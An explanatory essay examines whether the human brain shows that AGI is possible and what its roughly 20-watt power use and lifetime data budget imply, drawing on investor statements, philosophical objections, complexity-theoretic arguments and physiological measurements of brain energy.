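# The human brain as an existence proof and efficiency benchmark for artificial general intelligence

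## What is claimed when the brain is called an existence proof?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a person can learn to speak in a few years and to practise law in a couple of decades more. People who build or forecast artificial intelligence use the brain in two ways. They use it as an existence proof when they argue that something is possible because an instance of it already exists. They are usually arguing for the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. They use the brain as an efficiency benchmark when they measure AI systems' energy or data consumption against it. The comparison is about as old as electronic computing, and it now appears both in forecasts of when AGI will arrive and in investors' stated reasons for funding companies.

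Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco research laboratory that the brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded with Aidan Smith in late 2025, is a current example. In a TechCrunch interview of February 2026, one of the founders called the brain an existence proof that there are learning algorithms other than the ones in use, and the company calls the brain the floor, not the ceiling. In startups.gallery's *Flapping Airplanes*, an entry in a directory of young companies, the same reasoning applies to data. "The proof that this is possible is all around us", the entry reads, since people exceed AI after seeing at most a few billion tokens of text by adulthood. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than a word.)

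Investors have put money behind the idea by funding the AI lab Flapping Airplanes. Index Ventures' *Taking Flight* (January 2026) cites the small amount of data people need in suggesting that "entirely new learning paradigms" may be possible. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, David Cahn writes for Sequoia Capital about models inspired by "the data efficiency of biology". The company raised $180 million in January 2026. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October it had raised another $1 billion and still had no product on sale.

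The company estimates that today's systems need between a hundred thousand and a million times as much data as a person does, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. That is hard to reconcile with "a few billion" tokens for a person. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the training data of the largest models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and 100 trillion divided by three billion is only about 33,000. The same essay gets close to the company's figure by using a lower count for a person. It assumes 2,000 words heard or read an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, which gives a ratio of 500,000 for a model trained on 100 trillion. The two counts don't strictly conflict, because "at most a few billion" is an upper limit. But the choice between them changes the estimated human advantage by more than a factor of ten, and neither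 includes anything a child sees or touches apart from words.

### Neurons, parameters and FLOP

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals, and an adult brain has about 86 billion of them. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down a long fibre to the synapses, the junctions with other cells. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next cell's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of that voltage change as one number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the history of activity in the two cells, and most neuroscientists think such changes in weight are a large part of learning.

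*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, sets out this simple version. It then lists half a dozen other kinds of signalling that this version omits, including gases that diffuse between cells and electric fields that affect neighbouring neurons.

Artificial neural networks borrow their basic structure from the brain. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how strongly its units influence one another, and they correspond loosely to synaptic weights. Training sets the parameters by running the model on many examples while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce errors. Inference is the use of the model after training. Engineers count the computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and they rate a machine by how many it performs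 per second (FLOP/s).

Training a model takes far more computation than a single inference. In an example Carlsmith gives, the image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture, while its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times more. A brain has no such division, because it goes on learning while it works. Anyone who compares a brain with a model has to choose between the model's training and inference computation, and that choice can matter more than any uncertainty about the brain.

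### Four claims

Remarks like those of Flapping Airplanes and its investors run together four claims:

- General intelligence is physically possible.
- It is possible at about 20 watts.
- It is possible from the data of one human lifetime.
- Machines could do better still.

A single human brain is enough to show that general intelligence is physically possible. The claim that artificial general intelligence is possible also requires showing or assuming that something people build could do whatever the brain does to produce intelligence. Carlsmith assumes this at the start and asks how powerful the computer would have to be.

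Testing the 20-watt claim requires measuring power use and deciding what to count, for example whether to include the heart and lungs that supply the brain, or the years of upbringing. Even a perfect measurement of living cells would show that physics permits intelligence at that power, but it wouldn't show whether silicon chips can match it. Some investors are betting on energy efficiency specifically. Stanciuc mentions Flourish, a company run by Internet Explorer co-creator Thomas Reardon, which was reportedly raising about $500 million for brain-inspired AI that uses less energy.

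Lifetime data is harder to interpret, because the amount a person has seen means little unless we also know what the person started with. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and a prior is whatever the learner brings to the task before seeing its data. A teenager learns to drive in some thirty hours, but *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that those hours are only the last step after about two decades of earlier learning. Evolution may have contributed as well. If it contributed a lot, the brain proves that general intelligence is possible from a lifetime's data plus an inherited prior, and an engineer would have to supply that prior too.

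These claims are separable in practice. A machine that matched people across all cognitive tasks would still be an AGI even if it drew megawatts of power and had read everything ever written. Doubting that chips will ever approach the brain's efficiency is therefore not a reason to doubt that AGI is possible.

The brain can't be an existence proof that machines could do better than the brain. Support for that claim has to come from physical limits on computation, or from evidence that evolution was working under restrictions, such as the size of a skull, that engineers can ignore. The brain does give an upper bound on the minimum power that general intelligence requires. If it runs on 20 watts, that minimum is 20 watts or lower, but the brain doesn't show how much lower. Carlsmith notes a similar asymmetry in estimates of computing power, where it is easier to show that some amount is enough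 than to show that no smaller amount would be.

### Having an example and having a method

An existence proof differs from a construction, which is a procedure for making the thing. With the brain, researchers have the example and lack the procedure. (Parents produce new brains all the time, but not by a method anyone can transfer to a chip.)

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows how little an example can help. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had yet built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Poor instruments are only part of the trouble. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used analogues of their field's standard methods to study a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor in which they could observe and alter anything. They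 found interesting structure in the data but did not arrive at a meaningful account of how the chip processes information, even though a full account exists because engineers designed it.

A technology is possible if the laws of nature allow it, and feasible if engineers could build it with tools and money they have or could get. Calling it near is a claim about when it will arrive. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that computers in 2020 already had the arithmetic speed to match the brain, but warned that this did not imply human-level AI "anytime soon", since the right software might be very hard to create.

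Investors tend to fund what looks feasible, whatever founders say about what is possible. Cahn describes the research approach that Flapping Airplanes represents as a spread of bets, some running five to ten years and many with a low chance of working. Jerry Tworek's Core Automation, the other company that The Decoder covers, is aiming for models that need 100 times less data. That would be two of the five or six orders of magnitude that Flapping Airplanes believes can be gained. By October 2026, Asher Spector was telling Bloomberg, in remarks that Stanciuc quotes, that a 10% gain in the performance of each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". It no doubt would be, but a gain that small is believable without the brain as an existence proof.

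### Birds and aircraft

Birds are the usual analogy, and the company's name alludes to it. Birds showed people that something heavier than air could fly, but not how to build a flying machine or when one would work. Leonardo da Vinci drew a flapping machine in the fifteenth century that could not have flown. Designers based their attempts on bird flight for centuries, and Air & Space's *Ready, Set, Flap* describes the wing as extraordinarily complex. Around 1800, George Cayley worked towards a fixed wing. Otto Lilienthal, who had studied storks with his brother, flew the first successful hang gliders in the 1890s and later returned to flapping wings. He died after losing control of a glider. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 kept the curved wing for lift but used an engine and propellers for thrust.

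Progress in aviation came from working out which features of a bird were needed for flight and which were there only because of the bird's biology. Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* describes pilots who defend high-mounted wings by pointing out that birds have them. Birds have them because muscles work by contracting, so the muscles that pull the wing down must sit below it. An aircraft has no such muscles, so its wing can go elsewhere. Nobody yet knows whether the brain's spikes are a similar biological workaround, for sending signals along a wet fibre, or are essential to how it learns so quickly.

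The bird analogy also bears on the claim that machines could outperform the brain. The heaviest flying birds weigh around 20 kilograms, and none flies faster than sound, so birds did not show that a loaded airliner or a supersonic jet was possible. People learned that from aerodynamics and from building aircraft. Aircraft still don't outperform birds at everything. An airliner cannot land on a branch, and engineers still develop flapping drones because they may manoeuvre better than other designs.

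The analogy with flight fails in at least two ways. It is easy to tell whether a machine flies, but people disagree about which tasks an AGI must do and how well. The Wrights could also measure a wing's lift in a wind tunnel before flying it, and neuroscience has no comparable instrument for intelligence. Carlsmith reports that researchers don't know what task most brain circuits perform, which makes it hard to tell whether a model of a circuit is any good.

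The flight analogy is also awkward for a company called Flapping Airplanes. Cahn reads the name as a nod to a more biological idea of machine intelligence, and Index Ventures reads it as a willingness to build "a different kind of airplane". In aviation, fixed wings prevailed over flapping ones, and James DeLaurier, a professor in Toronto, was still taxi-testing a piloted flapping aircraft long after jets had become routine. A sceptic could compare today's models, which need a lot of data, to fixed-wing aircraft, and the brain's ability to learn from little data to a bird's agility, which is admirable but unnecessary for carrying passengers. The founders could answer that current models are more like the contraptions that preceded George Cayley's fixed-wing designs. The history of flight doesn't show who is right, because the features that matter seem obvious only after someone has flown.

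### Earlier comparisons

Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" considers the brain's storage in estimating how much a machine would need. Turing cited estimates for the brain from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, favored the lower ones, and supposed that thinking used only a small fraction. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with storage of around 10⁹ bits would play the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by written questions. It would play well enough that an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks converts Turing's figure to 125 megabytes and compares it with the 700 gigabytes of parameters in ChatGPT-3.5, almost 6,000 times as much. Turing could still have been right about the minimum, because a large machine that converses well proves that its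 size is sufficient but not that a smaller one would fail, and the same is true of the brain.

John von Neumann explicitly compared the efficiency of brains and computers in *The Computer and the Brain*, which was unfinished at his death and published in 1958. He put the brain's power at about ten watts and its neuron count at about ten billion, or a billionth of a watt per neuron, compared with five to ten watts for a vacuum tube. Neurons were far slower than tubes, and he concluded that natural systems tend to use many slow components working in parallel, while engineers tend to use fewer, faster ones. He was more cautious about the brain's methods, suspecting that its internal language was not that of written mathematics. If so, comparing components would not reveal how the whole brain computes.

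Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, estimated the brain's computing power and extrapolated the growth of computer power to predict when machines would match it. Both expected human-level machines in the first half of this century. Critics objected that hardware is useless without the right software. Both men had considered this problem. Moravec argued that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI", so software would follow once machines were fast enough, and Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to the question. Machine learning has since strengthened the objection, because a computer that can run a brain-like model may be far too small to train one. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy, therefore used estimates of the brain's computation to predict when people could afford the training.

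## Does the brain show that general intelligence can be built?

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2023), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, gives the existence argument in a sentence: machines that think like humans must be possible, because they have been all over the landscape for millennia. The machines in question are people. To get from them to something engineers could build, the argument needs four premises:

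1. Human intelligence is general, in whatever sense the conclusion requires.
2. The brain produces that intelligence by physical processes alone.
3. Some other physical system could do the same.
4. Engineers can find such a system.

AGI is possible if the first three hold. Whether engineers can find the system is a question of feasibility, which has led to the most technical of the disputes below.

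### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. He said that people are bad at chess, for example, because brains lack the memory to explore many branching lines of play, and that machines now beat them easily.

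Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorem, a result in learning theory that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. But he called the brain an approximate Turing machine, referring to an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He claimed that an architecture like the brain's could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all.

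Two months later, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, and they think it would hardly matter if it were, because people with finite memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A simple calculation supports their point about memory. Specifying an arbitrary yes-or-no rule for 50-bit inputs takes 2⁵⁰ bits, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, which is more than the highest estimate of the brain's storage capacity that Turing cited in 1950.

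So LeCun is right that no brain is general over everything computable, and Hassabis had already conceded most of that. The appeal to Turing machines does little to show that the brain is general, because a laptop is an approximate Turing machine too, and being able to run any program is much less than being able to learn it from examples.

The existence argument rests on a much weaker claim, that people can do the cognitive tasks that people do, which is hard to deny. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that AGI is undefined until someone states which tasks count, how often each comes up and what resources the system may use. Human work and human lives supply a rough version of that list. However, the same paper proves that small changes in the mix of tasks can change whether a system qualifies, so two careful people could disagree about a given machine. But if human intelligence is a specialism,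 as LeCun holds, a machine needs to acquire only that specialism to match people. Goldfeder and colleagues do not doubt that machines could do so. They object to the word "general", and to human abilities as the target, because they want AI to learn important things that people can't do.

It is harder to say whose tasks the machine has to match. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish what an average educated person can do from what people can do when each specialises, one in medicine and another in plumbing. Hassabis has the larger range in mind. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he calls the brain "the only existence proof that we know of" for general intelligence. He adds that nobody will know for sure that a system is fully general until it matches everything the brain's architecture is known to do, including the work of the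 great scientists and artists.

No single brain has learned the full range of human trades. The evidence for that range comes from billions of brains with nearly the same design and very different educations. It shows that one design can learn any of these trades, but not that one 20-watt system can hold all of them at once.

### Physical processes alone

Damage, drugs and electric current all change how people think, often in specific ways. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, though he could still hold a conversation and learn new motor skills. Anaesthetics remove awareness at predictable doses. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied current to the exposed cortex of awake patients, some heard music.

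All this shows that thought depends on the brain, but not that thought is entirely physical. A dualist, who believes the mind is something over and above the physical, can compare the brain to a radio, which goes silent when broken even though the broadcast comes from elsewhere. Better evidence is that physiologists can explain a neuron's spikes by the movement of ions, and nobody has found neurons firing in ways that require a non-physical cause. But nobody has measured a whole living brain finely enough to rule out small departures from known physics, so the premise that thought is physical rests partly on the success of physics elsewhere.

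Some dualists deny the premise. John Eccles, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on nerve cells, proposed that the mind acts on the brain by changing the odds that a synapse releases its chemical signal. If he was right, a perfect copy of the brain's physics would still lack one of the causes of human behaviour.

Other dualists think that conscious experience is non-physical but that physical causes can explain everything a person says and does, so they can accept the premise as it applies to abilities. The philosopher David Chalmers holds a view of this sort, and in *The Singularity* he still takes seriously an argument from the brain to human-level AI. Dualism therefore threatens the existence argument only in a form like Eccles's, which predicts that neurons will sometimes violate the laws of physics.

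A brain needs a body and years among other people before it can do anything we would call intelligent. These are physical too, but an engineer may have to supply an equivalent.

### Other materials

The usual reason for thinking that intelligence could exist outside biology is multiple realisability, the idea that different physical systems can perform the same function. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with sorting. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Insertion sort takes the items one by one and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Either method can run on a computer, in a brain, in a system of water pipes or in a group of people following rules.

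Sorting is easy to reproduce in different materials because only the final order matters, whereas digestion is harder to reproduce because it has to break down actual food. The premise holds only if intelligence is like sorting in this respect, and the sorting example alone can't show that it is.

Simulation gives a more direct argument. *Emulation argument for human-level AI*, a short reference entry, sets out the version that Chalmers formalised. It argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that if they do there will be AI, so there will be AI before long unless something intervenes. Emulating a brain here means running a model detailed enough to reproduce what the brain does. The premise about other materials does not depend on the forecast that this will be possible before long. It is enough that the emulation could exist on some computer,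 however large and slow.

The argument assumes that a computer can calculate the brain's physics precisely enough to reproduce its intelligence. This may require less precision than it seems to. Neurons are noisy, and a person put back into exactly the same situation would probably not do the same thing. A simulation could therefore diverge from the original brain within a second and still behave like an ordinary, intelligent brain.

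A common objection is that a model of a thing isn't the thing. The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston* points out that a pilot who flies from Melbourne to London in a simulator is still in Melbourne afterward. A simulated fire doesn't burn anything, and on this view there is no reason to expect a simulated brain to think.

Whether a simulation is good enough depends on what people want from the original. People want heat from a fire and transport from an aeroplane, and a simulation provides neither. But a simulated calculator gives real sums, and a simulated chess player wins real games. Most of what people want from an AGI, such as answers, plans, designs and proofs, is of this second kind. The essay objects to computers as the means, but accepts that another physical system could do the job and proposes building artificial brain tissue from the materials of the chip industry.

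### Penrose's objection

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the physicist Roger Penrose argued that the brain does something no computer can do or even simulate. He built on an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, which starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931.

Penrose argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that mathematical understanding is not computation. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. For any such system F that is consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. Because F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. Penrose then supposes that F captures every method a mathematician has for establishing truths of arithmetic. The mathematician studies F, sees that it is consistent, and concludes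 that G is true. F cannot reach that conclusion, so it does not capture all the mathematician's methods. The same argument applies to any other proposed system.

The problem is the phrase "sees that it is consistent". Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional too. To do better than F, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But an F that described everything a mathematician's brain does would be far too complicated to check, and it might well be inconsistent, since mathematicians make mistakes. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) lists Alan Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman among those who worried about claims that assume human infallibility. Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion than Penrose, that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic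 that no human mind could ever solve.

Penrose's argument also requires a physical process that computers can't simulate. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff looked for it in quantum effects inside microtubules, thin protein tubes that help give cells their shape. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such quantum states would break down in 10⁻¹³ seconds or less, while a neuron takes around a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated much longer times. No experiment has yet found a non-computable process in the brain.

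Penrose attributes the brain's abilities to physics, so even if he is right, a device that used the same physics might have them too. His objection would rule out AGI on digital computers, which nearly everyone in the field is trying to build, but not AGI in general.

### Searle's objection

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle proposed a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols, copies out whatever the book prescribes, and passes back answers that a Chinese speaker would take for a native's, but he doesn't understand the questions or the answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing the man doesn't do, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. He thought that understanding depends on the causal powers of brain tissue,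 much as photosynthesis depends on the chemistry of plants.

Many philosophers have replied that the man is only part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. People have argued about this for more than forty years.

Searle's story, though, assumes from the start that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, and that assumption is what matters for the existence argument. His objection concerns understanding and consciousness, and he was willing to grant the machine any level of performance. Goldfeder and colleagues describe a view, which they trace to Searle, that a system without subjective experience could pass every test of AGI and still only be simulating intelligence. They set this view aside because it gives engineers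 no test that a system could fail.

Anyone who judges AGI by what a system can do can therefore accept everything Searle says. Anyone who wants a machine that understands in his sense, or that is conscious, needs a further premise about which materials can support consciousness, and the brain can't supply that one. (Searle didn't say that only living things could think. He allowed that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain would do it.)

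### Evolution as evidence about the search

Even if a suitable machine could exist, engineers would still have to find a design for it. Optimists argue that they should be able to, because natural selection produced general intelligence without a plan, favouring intelligence only where it helped animals to reproduce. Engineers can plan ahead, borrow designs from one another and test directly for the abilities they want, so on this argument they should also succeed, and faster than evolution did.

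One weakness is that a blind search can succeed if it is large enough, and evolution ran across a whole planet for billions of years. Forecasters have tried to estimate how large that search was.

Another, less obvious weakness is that only planets where intelligence has evolved have anyone to ask how easily it evolves. People would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet whether this happens on one suitable planet in ten or one in a billion billion. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Because of it, we can infer very little from the human brain's existence alone about how lucky evolution had to be.

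Evidence from other animals partly avoids this problem, because humans could have evolved on a planet without intelligent octopuses. In slides on the website of MIRI, a research institute in California, Carl Shulman considers octopuses, crows and elephants, whose last common ancestor was something like a flatworm. All three lineages became fairly intelligent, which suggests that getting from the flatworm to the crow is not very hard. Shulman gives three possible interpretations: human-level intelligence may also evolve fairly easily; the last step, from crow or chimpanzee to human, may be the improbable one; or the flatworm's nervous system may itself have been a rare piece of luck, an easily extended design that all its descendants inherited.

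Only the first of these readings is clearly encouraging for engineers. But even if evolution was lucky, engineers don't need the same luck, because they can study the brain it produced. How much that helps depends on what the brain contains. Tooby thinks evolution gave the brain many powerful tricks and heuristics, and a long list of separate tricks would take much longer to find or copy than a few general learning rules.

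### The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues

van Rooij and colleagues say that the search cannot succeed in practice. They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that it is possible in principle to reproduce it. They then set out to prove that producing human-like intelligence by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources it takes grow out of all proportion as situations get more complicated. One of their epigraphs is from the philosopher Jerry Fodor: "possible in principle bakes no bread."

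The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has better conditions than any real one. She can draw as many samples as she likes of situations and of what people did in them, free of error and bias. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She also has a guarantee that some program short enough for her to store does behave like a human. She needs to find a program A that does slightly better than chance:

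Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here, s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains the behaviours a person might show in s. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, though no faster than one over some power of n. The required accuracy can be barely above chance. With two possible behaviours, one of them human, and a margin of 1/n², a program for 100-bit situations would only have to be right 50.01% of the time. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time she tries.

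The proof works by contradiction. It uses a puzzle that supplies labelled examples and a promise that either some short program labels them all correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than chance. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, although nobody has proved it. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could run it on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and if it didn't, the second would. This would solve the puzzle quickly, so Ingenia's method can't exist.

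Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy". It may look human in casual tests, but they argue that rigorous tests will reveal errors in exponentially many situations.

The theorem assumes that a suitable program exists and concerns only the work of finding it, so the existence of brains does not refute it. A solution that exists is often hard to find. For example, someone given the product of two large primes knows that it has factors but may need an impractically long time to recover them.

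Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives a better reply. The samples in the story about Ingenia come from human behaviour, but the proof lets them come from any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution, and computer scientists had known something close to that since the 1980s. Human behaviour is one particular distribution with a lot of structure. For instance, chess players' moves nearly always obey the rules.

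To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to labeling photographs from the ImageNet collection. The same mathematics then "proves" that no program can learn to label them, although programs learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would even imply that learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average is intractable.

Successful programs had an inductive bias, a built-in lean towards certain kinds of pattern, that happened to suit photographs. Guerzhoy thinks a proof about human-like AI would first need an exact definition of "human-like", and would have to rule out a bias that suits human behaviour. No learner could predict some of the things people do, such as writing in a cipher with a secret random key, but failing to predict those wouldn't make a machine any less intelligent.

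Guerzhoy's criticism seems decisive against the theorem as a statement about AGI. Children are also evidence against it, because they learn to behave like people within a couple of decades by watching and talking to people. van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution had already put much of the solution into the child. But Ingenia may use any method, including one with the same head start built in.

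None of this shows that the search is easy. Guerzhoy says that nobody has proved human behaviour learnable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. Whether human thought has structure that makes it learnable is an empirical question. In the conversation with Manyika, Hassabis says that an average protein has roughly 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, far too many to try one by one. His company's program, AlphaFold, learned from about 150,000 known structures which shapes were plausible, and can predict a new one in seconds. He suspects that most natural systems have structure that a neural network could learn in this way. If human thought is one of them, the size of the search space is not much of an obstacle.

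### Evidence from machines themselves

Mathematics has since provided an example, closer to thought, of a machine solving particular problems from a class that is hard in the worst case. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of a given length is NP-hard in general, for much the same reasons as Ingenia's task. Yet Hassabis and Manyika recount that Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini model, solved enough problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, to reach gold-medal level.

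For most of the history of AI, the best answer to someone who doubted that a machine could find a difficult proof was that mathematicians do it, and their brains are machines. Now computers have found such proofs too. These results don't refute Penrose, since a computable system can prove a great many theorems without proving its own Gödel sentence. But they make it hard to maintain that finding a difficult proof requires something computers lack. For this ability, the premise that another physical system could do what the brain does no longer depends on multiple realisability or simulated neurons.

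It is less clear how far this extends to other abilities. In remarks reported by The Decoder, LeCun describes intelligence as the ability to deal with a new problem without prior training for it, and says current language models lack it. Olympiad problems partly test this ability because the organisers set new ones every year, though a model may have trained on many similar ones.

Hassabis set a different standard. He told Manyika that AI systems lacked consistency and could not yet come up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis. He thought doing so was much harder than solving a difficult problem. Contest results don't meet that standard, because the examiners supply the questions, and success in mathematics alone is weak evidence of broad ability. Hassabis also suggested training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it arrived at general relativity,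 as Einstein did in 1915. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he said that AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

Hassabis has called learning almost a defining feature of AGI, and in an interview that CMSWire published, the interviewer objected that models cannot learn continually and have a "goldfish brain". By contrast, a surgeon can take up Portuguese at fifty without forgetting how to operate, and the surgeon's brain does both on about 20 watts. Machines now provide separate evidence for many of the abilities involved, some of it at a level few people reach. But brains are still the only evidence that one system can combine human breadth, decades of learning and very low power.

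## What do the brain's 20 watts measure?

Physiologists calculate the brain's power by measuring how much oxygen or glucose it takes from the blood, then working out how much energy its fuel releases.

The oxygen measurement needs two blood samples, one from any convenient artery and one from the internal jugular vein, which drains the brain. The difference between them is the oxygen that each millilitre of blood gave up on the way through. It doesn't show how much blood went through. Kety and Schmidt (1948), in *The Nitrous Oxide Method for the Quantitative Determination of Cerebral Blood Flow*, got round this by having people breathe a mixture containing 15% nitrous oxide for ten minutes while they drew blood from both vessels. The brain absorbs the gas until it is in balance with the blood, and the faster the blood flows, the sooner that happens. The gas that an organ takes up must equal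 the gas that arrives minus the gas that leaves, so the flow in millilitres per 100 grams of brain per minute is

F = 100 · S · V(10) / ∫₀¹⁰ [A(t) − V(t)] dt

Here A and V are the concentrations of nitrous oxide in the artery and the vein, t is the time in minutes, and S corrects for the gas dissolving slightly differently in brain and in blood. S was very close to 1. In one group of patients, blood flow averaged about 54 ml a minute per 100 grams of brain. The brain took about 6.2 ml of oxygen from each 100 ml of blood, so 100 grams of brain used about 3.3 ml of oxygen a minute.

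The jugular vein also carries blood from the face and scalp, which could contaminate samples meant to come from the brain. Kety and Schmidt injected dye into the artery that supplies those areas and found that outside blood made up less than 3% of their samples on average, and 6.5% at worst. They also sampled the left and right jugular veins of ten patients at the same time, and the two sides differed by about as much as repeated measurements on one side did.

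### From oxygen to watts

Kety later put the average for healthy people at close to 3.5 ml of oxygen per 100 grams of brain per minute, according to *Where Is the Oxygen?*, a review from December 2025. An average brain weighs about 1.4 kg, so it uses about 49 ml of oxygen a minute. Burning glucose releases about 21 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so the brain uses about 17 watts. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figure.

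The popular figure of 20 watts often comes from a cruder calculation, in which a resting adult uses about 100 watts and the brain takes a fifth of that. Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain* collects several versions of this calculation. Starting from a diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day gives 23 watts instead.

The 20-watt figure can also be calculated from the brain's glucose uptake. According to BioNumbers' *Relationship between oxygen and glucose metabolism in normal young adult human brain*, 100 grams of brain take up 31 micromoles of glucose and 156 of oxygen a minute. If the whole brain burned all the glucose it took up at that rate, it would release about 20 watts. But each molecule of glucose needs six of oxygen to burn, so the oxygen is enough for only 26 of the 31 micromoles. Kety had noticed a smaller mismatch of this kind and supposed that the brain uses some glucose without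 oxidising it. On the BioNumbers figures, the brain takes in fuel at a rate of roughly 20 watts and burns about 17 watts of it.

For most purposes the difference is too small to matter, since estimates of the brain's computation vary by many orders of magnitude. It matters more that the measurement includes the energy for everything living brain tissue does, whether or not it contributes to thinking, and excludes the energy used by the heart, lungs and gut that deliver the fuel.

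### ATP and the cost of a spike

Cells use glucose to make adenosine triphosphate (ATP), a molecule that powers most of the work inside them. Each glucose molecule yields about 30 ATP, and roughly half of its energy turns to heat.

Neurons use much of their ATP to pump ions. A resting neuron keeps sodium mostly outside its membrane and potassium mostly inside, with a voltage of about 60 millivolts across the membrane. During spikes and incoming signals, ions flow down their electrochemical gradients, which takes no ATP. Pumps in the membrane then push the ions back, using one ATP for every three sodium ions. Ions also leak through a resting membrane, so even a silent neuron has to keep pumping.

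In *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated an energy budget for rodent grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and most of the synapses. They calculated how many ions each kind of signaling event lets into the cell, converted that number to the ATP needed to pump the ions back out, and multiplied by how often the event happens. Spikes were the largest item in their budget.

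Eleven years later the largest item had changed. Attwell and Laughlin had calculated the least sodium that could produce a spike and multiplied it by four, because in the squid's giant nerve fibre sodium and potassium flow in opposite directions at the same time and partly cancel out. Recordings from mammalian cortex later showed much less overlap, and put the factor at 1.24. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, redid the sums:

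| Share of signalling energy in rodent cortex | Attwell and Laughlin | Howarth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Currents in the receiving cell | 34% | 50% |
| Resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter | 6% | 9% |

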